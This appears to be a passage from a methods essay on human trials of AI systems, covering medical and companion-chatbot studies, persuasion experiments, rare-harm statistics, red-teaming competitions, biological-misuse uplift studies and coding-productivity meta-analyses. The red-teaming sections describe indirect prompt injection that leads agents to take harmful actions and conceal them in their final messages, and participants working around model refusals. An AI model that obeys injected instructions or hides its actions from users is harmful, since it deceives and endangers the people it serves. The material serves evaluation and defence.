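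A trial's result also depends on its mix of cases. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points for minor complaints and lowers it by 10 points for emergencies. A trial with equal numbers of each would find no average effect. If 95% of the questions people ask are about minor complaints, the average effect in ordinary use is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = +9 points. But this average isn't a good measure of benefit, because one missed haemorrhage can outweigh many unnecessary trips to the doctor. Researchers therefore need to report emergencies separately and say how they weigh one kind of error against another.

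Participants used the models between August and October 2024, so the results are for systems that are now two years old. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance, since newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but they say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Their finding that test scores did not predict people's results is a good reason for that doubt.

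### Four weeks of assigned conversation

Harm to wellbeing is harder to put in a written case because it may develop over months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers recruited adults in the United States through an online panel and paid $100 to those who completed the study. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed it.

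Participants had to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned the form and subject of these conversations. The form was text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. The subject was a daily personal question (such as what the participant was most grateful for), a daily impersonal one, or anything the participant liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with life.

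Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays as another possible cause. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores. Participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so this comparison wasn't randomised either. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports a weak correlation between socialising less at the start and using the chatbot more.

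Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text, but the main analysis weakened the comparison by adjusting for daily use, which the assignment itself affected. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and the voice groups 5.56 and 6.16. At the same amount of daily use, the voice groups were less dependent than the text group, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 5. But someone who spends six minutes a day on text is an unusually keen user, while six minutes is typical for voice, so comparing the two could make voice look healthier than it is. An intention-to-treat comparison would avoid this problem because it would not adjust for use.

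The timing of the first measurements could also hide an effect. The researchers measured baseline dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, because participants needed some experience of the chatbot to answer the questions. Any dependence that developed in the first few days was included in the baseline.

### Heavy and vulnerable users

The average participant used the chatbot for 5.32 minutes a day, just over the required five, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

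Phang and colleagues looked for such people among ChatGPT's ordinary users. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode to their sample, and they followed them for up to three months. Automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as seeking comfort or using the chatbot to relieve loneliness, without any person reading the text. Among about 6,000 heavy users who wrote mostly in English, most rarely or never triggered any given classifier. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

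An average over all users can miss harm concentrated in such a small group. The surveys that accompanied the platform study had a similar weakness. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 replies to a pop-up questionnaire and caution that users who chose to answer may differ from those who did not.

On the platform, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people could not choose between the two, voice users did not clearly show more of these signs. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. Assigning people to voice or text therefore makes the test of voice fairer, but it also means that the voice group includes a smaller share of the users people worry about, those who seek out a voice to confide in.

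The trial's exclusion rules could also have hidden harm. Fang and colleagues excluded people who missed the daily task for three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, did not complete certain surveys within 72 hours after they were sent, or used the wrong form of the chatbot. These rules improve treatment fidelity, but they also remove from the results any participant who stops because the conversations upset her or who becomes too depressed to fill in surveys.

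Suppose the chatbot seriously harmed 2% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 51 people, and 80% of those harmed dropped out or broke a rule. About ten would remain among the 981 who completed the study, so the researchers would see a rate of 1%, half the true one. If everyone harmed had left, they would see none. Researchers can reduce this error by asking everyone who leaves two or three questions about their health, and by paying them to answer even if they have stopped using the chatbot.

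Some vulnerable people never enrol. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up for 28 days of questionnaires, and an ethics committee may well require researchers to exclude them. In the trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, which is designed to act as a friend or partner. Participants who had used one reported more dependence at the end. Every survey also appropriately listed sources of mental health support, but most people who use a chatbot alone at home receive no such reminder.

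### Newer trials of emotional reliance

A later experiment shows how the length of a study can change its conclusion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of the open model Llama 3.1, made by altering its internal activity, that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions encouraged a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the user's life. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

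In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. But over the same month participants became sadder about conversations ending, and more so with the warm versions. At the end, people who had used a warm version scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. After a single conversation the difference was 1.3 points, which could have been due to chance. A one-session trial would therefore have found that people like warm chatbots but missed most of the attachment.

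Sadness might not have kept rising at the same rate in a longer trial, because most of the rise came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

The choice of outcome mattered as much as the length. Over four weeks, warm and cold versions had no detectably different effects on emotional or social health, although people liked them, missed them and wanted more of them to different degrees. Measuring only liking would have made the warm versions look good, and measuring only attachment might have made them look harmful, but the health measures support neither conclusion.

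Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their attachment to it rose or fell. They found that 23% became more attached while liking the AI less, which they regard as a sign of dependency forming. About a quarter of people would show this pattern if the two ratings moved up or down independently and at random, so the percentage is not alarming in itself. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The pattern is not a clinical diagnosis, and the researchers warn that their general-population sample may not reflect what happens to vulnerable users.

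This trial also lacked a group that used no AI for the month. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) came closer, assigning some participants to three weeks with a companion chatbot and others to word games. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers checked how much each group still used what it had been given. Continued use after nobody requires it is a better sign of reliance than anything people do while researchers are telling them to log in.

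The effect of an AI companion on loneliness depends on what it replaces. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking with a human stranger. In another study, texting an AI companion daily relieved loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly in person first. An AI companion may therefore help someone who would otherwise watch videos but harm someone who would otherwise text a friend.

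### Conversations that people are paid to finish

In all these trials, and in most research on whether AI can change people's minds, people talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. Several experiments published in 2025 found that short conversations with a chatbot could shift opinions on policies and political candidates. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming toxic talk* that the participants were paid volunteers who reported their own attitudes, and that it is unclear who would have such a conversation unpaid.

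Between August 2023 and April 2024, Foote and colleagues worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities to invite 7,393 users whose comments had been removed as toxic to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. Users were free to ignore the invitation and were offered no payment, and 893 (12%) agreed. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the chatbot groups or to a control group that had no conversation. The median conversation had only three messages from each side. Many people reflected on what they had done and some expressed remorse, but any difference in behaviour between the chatbot groups and the control group over the following month was small enough to be due to chance.

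This doesn't refute the earlier experiments. The chatbots used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were weaker than later models, and changing a habit is harder than changing a survey answer. The Reddit experiment also shows how often people accept an invitation. If a conversation cut toxic comments by 10% among those who agreed to talk, and everyone invited had posted equally many, offering it to all of them would cut the total by only 1.2%. The wording of the invitation affected how many people accepted and which people they were. A message that referred directly to the removed comment drew 20% of users, and a gentler one drew 9%. Hostility was more common after the blunter message (29% of conversations against 11%), although the researchers had also changed the chatbots' instructions.

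Participants' ability to leave matters especially when researchers test a protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling people that a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points. Because everyone had to complete two rounds of conversation, the experiment cannot measure whether the warning makes people ignore the chatbot or leave sooner, which the paper acknowledges they could do in a real campaign.

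The warning might therefore protect people more than the experiment indicates. In an invented example, a conversation shifts opinions by 10 points without a warning and by 4 points with one. In an experiment that requires everyone to talk, the warning removes 60% of the effect. If talking is optional, and 12% of people talk without the warning but only 6% with it, the average shift among everyone contacted falls from 1.2 points to 0.24, a reduction of 80%. With or without the warning, the campaign also shifts opinions much less than the experimental results would suggest.

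Selecting a product in a shopping experiment is not the same as buying it at home, where a shopper can close the window and buy nothing. In one experiment described by *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted the one in five products that were sponsored. Even with a clear label and advance notice, 55.5% of participants selected a sponsored product, compared with about 20% expected from random choice. The researchers also measured sales, to test whether participants still wanted the product when they could have cash instead. Sales rates were between 30% and 39%, with no significant differences between conditions.

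Requiring participants to talk to a chatbot can exaggerate or understate its effect outside the study. The requirement probably overstates how many people an unwanted campaign would reach, but it can greatly understate how much exposure a willing user gets. Five minutes a day for four weeks is more than most people would spend with a stranger's political chatbot, but far less than some people spend with a companion chatbot.

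### Rare harms

Fang and colleagues monitored daily use for extreme cases and saw none. This is reassuring about the participants, but a trial of this size cannot rule out a harm that would affect millions of users.

Suppose a harm strikes each participant independently with probability p. The chance that n participants all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 1,000 participants:

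(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/n, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The table applies it to a service with 1.2 billion weekly users.

| Participants, none harmed | Approximate 95% upper limit | The same share of 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 36 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.6 million |
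| 10,000 | 0.03% | 360,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 36,000 |

A trial of 1,000 people with no event is compatible with any true number harmed from zero to about 3.6 million.

The limit also applies only to the length of the trial. If the risk is constant, a limit of 0.3% over four weeks corresponds to a limit of 3.8% over a year, which contains thirteen four-week periods (1 − 0.997¹³ = 0.038). If the risk grows as people become attached, the yearly risk could exceed 3.8%.

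These figures all assume that the participants are a random sample of users, which volunteers are not. Suppose 5% of users are vulnerable, a tenth of them come to harm, and nobody else does. The overall rate is 0.5%, or 6 million people out of 1.2 billion. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 50 vulnerable people, and the chance of seeing no harm would be less than 1%. If vulnerable people rarely volunteer and only five take part, that chance rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. The researchers would then probably report an upper limit of 0.3% when the true rate is 0.5%. If they had screened out every vulnerable person, they would see no harm however many people they recruited.

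A few cases of harm in a trial would not show that AI caused them, because some people come to harm without it. If a crisis happens to one person in 10,000 during the study period and a chatbot doubles that rate, a trial needs roughly 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All the wellbeing trials described here had fewer than 3,000 people.

Recruiting the people most at risk is more practical than sampling from all users. If only the heaviest 1% of users are at risk, a random sample of 1,000 includes about ten of them. If none of those ten is harmed, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 26%, or 3.1 million of the 12 million heavy users. If researchers drew all 1,000 participants at random from the heavy users and saw no harm, the limit would be 0.3%, or 36,000 people. They could randomly offer some existing heavy users a safeguard, such as a daily time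 limit, and compare them with the others, since it would be unethical to assign anyone to use a chatbot for hours a day.

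## Running red-team trials with recruited attackers

Researchers who study deliberate misuse can't recruit terrorists or fraudsters, so they ask law-abiding people to play the attacker. Three different designs are all called red teaming. In an open search, a team looks for any way to make an AI system fail. In a competition, many people attack the same systems under the same rules, and the organisers count the successful attacks. In a randomised misuse study, researchers give an AI system to some participants but not to others, and compare how well the two groups do a task that stands in for a harmful one.

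| | Open search | Competition | Randomised misuse study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | Whether particular failures exist | The share of attempts that succeed, for these entrants and rules | The average difference AI makes to these participants |
| Effort | The team's hours and skill | How often entrants try, and against which systems | Hours allowed in each group |
| Access | The public product, or a version without safeguards | What entrants know about the system and target | The AI version, and what the comparison group may use |
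| Payment | A salary or fee | Prizes for number, speed or first success | Hourly pay or a fee |
| Stopping rule | The end of the contract, or the first serious failure | A closing date | A time limit for each task |

The stopping rule can badly distort a success rate. A team might stop at its first success and report one success divided by the number of attempts. If each attempt to break a system has a 2% chance of working, a team that succeeds on its third attempt reports 33%, and a team that succeeds on its hundredth attempt reports 1%. The average reported rate over many such teams is about 8%, four times the true rate. Fixing the number of attempts in advance avoids this error.

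Payment also affects what people try. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition whose $171,800 prize fund rewarded total successes, speed, and being the first to break a system. Prizes for total successes encourage people to repeat attacks that already work, which raises the success rate but reveals little new, while prizes for being first encourage them to attack systems that nobody has broken.

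### One success and many failures

A single verified attack shows that a system can fail, but how much we can conclude from an unsuccessful search depends on who the attackers were.

Two hundred volunteers each make one attempt to break a safeguard. Four are experts, who each succeed with probability 30%. The other 196 each succeed with probability 0.5%. The average success rate is:

(4 × 0.30 + 196 × 0.005) / 200 ≈ 1.1%

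The chance that every volunteer fails is 0.7⁴ × 0.995¹⁹⁶, or about 9%, so the chance of at least one success is about 91%. The volunteers will therefore very probably break the safeguard, even though almost every attempt fails.

If 20% of real attackers were experts, their average success rate would be 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 6.4%, about six times the rate among the volunteers.

If four more ordinary volunteers had replaced the four experts, there would be a 37% chance that nobody succeeded. After 200 failures, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 1.5%. That limit would apply only to people like the volunteers, and an expert would still have a 30% chance of breaking the safeguard.

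Even a genuine success may be hard to repeat. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took successful attacks from a later competition and reran them on the same models. Many failed the second time, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that worked only once still shows that the failure is possible, but rerunning it is a way to measure how reliable the attack is.

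### What a competition's success rate counts

Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted both competitions on its website, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Entrants attacked AI agents that could use tools such as email or a shopping account. The later competition covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The earlier one also included attacks made in direct conversation with the agent.

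| | 2025 competition | Competition reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Prize fund | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Successes by another count | 12.7% of user sessions | 12.8% of attacks submitted for judging |

In each case the success rate is about 3% or about 13%, depending on the denominator. The 2025 organisers divided by user sessions, which could contain several attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divided by attempts, and entrants could make these freely before choosing which to submit.

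The attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. In most scenarios of the later competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final message to the user showed no sign of it. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, produced the harmful action about 16% of the time and met both requirements 8.5% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, the figures were roughly 2% and 0.5%.

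Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because entrants saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. They do not treat the results as an estimate of how often attacks happen, and none of these percentages measures the rate of harm in use.

The average success rate includes beginners' attempts and experts' rough drafts, while a real attacker can discard the drafts and send only what works. The average therefore should not be treated as an upper bound. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time when the researchers tried them on the other models.

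If a company's agent reads 10,000 emails a day and one email in 100,000 carries an attack, the agent receives an attack every 10 days on average. If attacks work 0.5% of the time, one succeeds every 2,000 days, but if the attackers all copy a message that works half the time, one succeeds every 20 days. A competition could report the same 0.5% success rate in both cases. The damage from each success depends on what the agent has permission to do.

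Attackers can also try more than once. The organisers of the 2025 competition ran 4,700 of its best attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attempt per target behaviour made models break their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, and ten attempts raised this to nearly 100% for most models.

Comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the absolute success rates if the models face similar attackers. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names, and most models had between 130 and 160 different attackers. In the 2025 competition, OpenAI's o3 was added late, after entrants had practised for weeks, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

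A few entrants can determine what a competition discovers. Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that had nearly the same wording and found five groups that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the five each came from a single entrant. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If the entrant behind it had not taken part, the organisers might have missed the most general weakness they found.

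*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which 217 of the 504 registrants were active. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one, which is about 42% and 15% of all registrants. Neither pair of figures shows how a random sample of security professionals would do, let alone one of criminals.

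### The misuse-planning studies of 2024

Competitions have no comparison group, so they can't measure uplift. RAND, a US research organisation, and OpenAI tried to measure it in two studies published in early 2024. Both used models from 2023, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the design problems remain.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 12 teams of three researchers to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans for feasibility from 1 to 9.

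The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference of −0.22 points (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help plan one, but a comparison of eight teams with four is weak support for that. Their test statistic implies a 95% interval for the difference of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so a modest benefit remains possible. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its result reflects its safeguards as well as its knowledge.

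Three additional teams suggest that the choice of participants mattered more than the AI. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were highly experienced with language models, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. That score is less impressive than it looks because the team started late and only four specialists scored its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers attribute the team's strong biology score mainly to diligent reading of published papers.

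The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested people individually and reports results for 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants wrote answers to five tasks covering different stages of making a biological threat, and graders scored them without knowing who had access to GPT-4.

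| Average gain with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of tests, though OpenAI says the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only outcome tested. The gains in completeness may not reflect better knowledge, since language models write long answers and people searching the internet don't always write down every detail they find.

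The experts gained more than the students, but they also used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The study therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the model version.

OpenAI also questions using significance tests for this purpose, because they are designed mainly to prevent false alarms, and missing a real danger may do far more harm. This is a good reason not to read "not significant" as "safe", but it doesn't make a gain of 0.88 points any more certain. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous.

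### Developers' and researchers' trials since 2025

Newer models have produced larger gains on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices several models at once and up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Novices with only the internet answered about 5% correctly, and those with AI answered over 17% correctly. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

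The study had few participants for its range of tasks. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did multiple-choice and written tasks over two months, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order. Another 47 people with programming experience mostly did one task each. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of those doing written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers. This pay arrangement also gave them little of an attacker's motive to succeed.

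The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so a more skilled user could probably get more from the same models. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards. That is worrying, though some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

Better answers in writing do not necessarily lead to success in a laboratory. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI did no better on the main outcome than novices without it.

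Anthropic reports several controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of them. Two firms supplied the participants, who worked in groups of 8 to 10, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. With nine people in each group, such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised scores by a very large amount, about 1.4 standard deviations. The institute listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose 2024 study it apparently did not count.

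Anthropic has since compared successive models in a virology trial. Participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Because it uses a current baseline, this comparison suits a decision about whether to release the newer model.

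The kind of participant these trials need is also changing. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic's assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Trials with novices can't test this, and experts are scarcer and more expensive. MCNAIR urges Anthropic to run larger evaluations with people and to develop new ones with outside organisations.

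### What the stand-ins leave out

Volunteers can perform an attacker's task more easily than they can match an attacker's determination. One of the RAND teams used the first page of its attack plan to dispute the premise of its scenario. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. These precautions are sensible, but they make the participants less like the attackers being studied.

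The rules also restrict how participants behave. RAND's teams had to use English-language sources and stay off the dark web. OpenAI limited its supervised sessions to five hours and took away the experts' phones. Since 98 of the 100 participants finished in time, the time limit may not have mattered much for those tasks, but it would matter for an attacker who could spend months on a plan and return to it after each failure.

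Other omissions make a volunteer's job easier than a real attacker's. Nobody in these studies had to buy materials without attracting attention, keep a secret from friends or risk prison. People in a competition lose only time if an attack fails, so they may try things they would not dare to try on a real bank. A trial may therefore overstate or understate the danger, depending on which of these differences matters more, and nobody has measured that.

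A trial's tasks can leave out an important part of an attacker's work. OpenAI gave each of its five tasks a different biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one working method. As a result, the study couldn't test whether AI helps people fit the stages together. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish uplift in knowledge, which a written plan can show, from what they call "real uplift", which people can show only by carrying out the procedure.

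OpenAI kept its sample small partly on ethical grounds, because every repetition of such a study exposes more people to dangerous information. Researchers have a stronger reason to recruit few people when the subject is more dangerous, and smaller samples make effects harder to detect.

Professional red teamers are not a cross-section of users or attackers. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or related work. The interviewees' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Ren and colleagues found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after a product's release. People who have never been in a vulnerable user's position may not know what to look for.

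### Reports of detected misuse

AI developers also publish reports on misuse detected on their own services. These reports cover people with a real motive, who are absent from every recruited trial. A confirmed case proves that somebody tried to misuse the system, and sometimes that they succeeded. But the number of detected cases is a lower limit on the total, and it can move in the opposite direction from the total.

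For example, a company that has 10,000 cases of misuse in one year and detects 2% of them will report 200. If misuse then falls by half and the company learns to detect 6%, it will report 300. Readers might conclude that misuse had risen by half.

Detection is also likely to miss the most capable attackers. In the earlier example, 20% of real attackers were experts. If there are 1,000 attackers, and the company catches half of the 800 ordinary ones but only 5% of the 200 experts, it will report 410 people, of whom ten (2.4%) are experts. That share is close to the 2% among the trial's volunteers, so the two sources would seem to agree. They would suggest a success rate of 1.1% or 1.2%, when the true rate is 6.4%.

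The later competition gives some idea of what victims might fail to notice. About half of the attacks that made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action also met the requirements for hiding it in the final message, compared with about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5. A user who reads only the final message would have no reason to report such an attack. The rules rewarded concealment, so these shares are probably higher than they would be for attackers who don't care about it.

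Mouton and colleagues cite a terrorism database in which 36 of 209,706 attacks over about 50 years used a biological weapon, with a median of zero deaths. This rarity suggests that obtaining information has not been the only obstacle. But public records of violence mostly predate capable AI and omit plots that people abandoned because they lacked help, so they can't show how many of those people would succeed with a current model.

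### Whether red teaming can reassure

The best-known criticism is that "red teaming" can mean almost anything. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six exercises, most run by AI companies. Some had a specific aim, such as investigating risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. The organisers published examples of their findings for only half of the exercises. Crowds working to a time limit tended to concentrate on areas where harmful answers were easy to produce, so more difficult areas may have gone untested.

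Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be useful, but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They are right when red teaming is used as reassurance. If a company announces that experts spent 500 hours attacking its model, readers learn little unless they also know who the experts were, what access they had, what counted as a failure and what the company did about the failures.

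Mouton and colleagues warn that too much standardisation produces defences against a fixed list of threats, while real attackers do something else. Organisers can let attackers choose what to try and still report the trial in a standard way. Most of the questions that Feffer and colleagues propose would allow this. For example, Feffer and colleagues ask which version of the model the team tested, whether the team's resources matched those of a realistic adversary and who is responsible for fixing what the team found.

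Red teaming can uncover weaknesses without typical participants, because a developer can work on a serious weakness whoever found it. The organisers of the later competition gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes that test AI. Recruiting unusually skilled people helps to uncover weaknesses, although it makes the average success rate less representative.

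Red-teamers need to keep looking for new attacks after a developer fixes a model, because retesting with old attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in the later competition, so a test using only those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score. But entrants who could invent their own attacks broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

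*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes using red teams to identify failures and field tests to find out how often those failures occur in regular use. This division works well for mistakes that ordinary users run into, but less well for deliberate misuse, because a field test with a thousand ordinary users may not include any attackers.

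## Comparing volunteer trials with field studies

Researchers have tested AI coding assistants both in laboratories and on programmers' ordinary work, so programming is a good case for comparing the two settings. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of productivity and sorted them by setting.

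| Setting | Estimates | Average effect, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | below 0.001 |
| Companies | 4 | 0.19 | 0.448 |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 0.01 | 0.975 |
| All settings | 16 | 0.33 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58) | 0.008 |

The averages for companies and open-source projects could easily be due to chance. Maier and colleagues conclude that the gains found in experiments "diminish substantially in more realistic contexts". They may be right, but the settings differ in too many other ways for the averages to establish this.

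### Why the laboratory effects look so large

Some studies timed a task and others counted commits (saved changes to a program's code). To combine them, Maier and colleagues used Hedges' g. This is the difference between the average with AI and the average without it, divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Hedges' g therefore depends on how much people vary as well as how much the AI helps.

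Suppose that everyone in a laboratory writes the same program. It takes 100 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and AI saves 20 minutes, so g is 20/30, or 0.67. In a company, developers' tasks vary widely. They make 10 commits a week on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and AI adds two, so g is 2/15, or 0.13. AI changes the average by 20% in both places, but g is five times as large in the laboratory. Maier and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with some of the non-randomised studies, where the only standard deviation available included long-standing differences between projects, which made the effect look smaller.

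Many field studies also measure access to AI rather than its use. Maier and colleagues note that researchers often did not check whether people used the tool. If a tenth of a project's programmers use an assistant and produce 20% more with it, the project's total output rises by only 2%.

All seven laboratory studies timed a task, but only two of the nine field estimates came from timed tasks. Maier and colleagues rated every laboratory study and three of the nine field estimates at high risk of bias. Across all settings, the estimates at higher risk averaged 0.50 and those at lower risk 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Because no laboratory study was at lower risk, nobody can tell from these data how much of the 0.73 comes from the setting and how much from flaws in the studies.

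The open-source group also doesn't represent people who never volunteered. One of its five estimates comes from METR's early-2025 trial, in which AI slowed down volunteers doing their own work.

The averages are also imprecise because each group has so few estimates. The p-value for companies implies a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 0.7, which includes both a moderate loss and nearly the whole laboratory effect. Differences between the three settings are still larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.005). They account for about 36% of the variation between studies, and much of the rest is unexplained. The true effect in another study like these 16 could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 1.3.

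Changing the outcome measured can matter as much as changing the setting. Maier and colleagues also combined 11 estimates of how AI affects learning to program. Students who had used AI did much better on exams that allowed it (0.76) but no better on exams that did not (−0.06).

### Measuring the gain as a percentage

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined 45 studies of many kinds of work, including advertising, customer support and tutoring. Where they could, they converted the results to percentage changes, which don't depend on how much workers vary. Their preferred estimate is an average productivity gain of about 17%.

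One analysis compared studies that randomly assigned access to AI with studies that relied on outside events, such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot's support for Python but not R. The average gain was about 1 percentage point lower in the randomised studies, with a standard error of 7 points, so there was no detectable difference.

The randomised studies did show a stronger effect when Coupé and Wu used a measure based on the correlation between AI use and productivity. Like Hedges' g, this measure shrinks when output varies for reasons unrelated to AI, as it does in most records of ordinary work. That may explain why the difference appeared on only one of the two measures, although the correlation measure also drew on more estimates.

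Neither comparison tests whether laboratory gains disappear in the workplace. Coupé and Wu grouped studies by whether they randomised, so a randomised experiment inside a company falls in the same group as one in a laboratory.

The 17% average is also uncertain, because studies with less precise estimates tended to report larger gains. This can happen when researchers don't publish small studies that find no effect. One standard correction for this lowers the average to 7.4%, while another gives 16.7%. Coupé and Wu prefer the second, following a common rule for choosing between them. They also found that the percentages given in 20 of the studies' abstracts averaged about 33%, so a manager who read only the abstracts would expect roughly twice the preferred estimate.

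### Experiments inside companies

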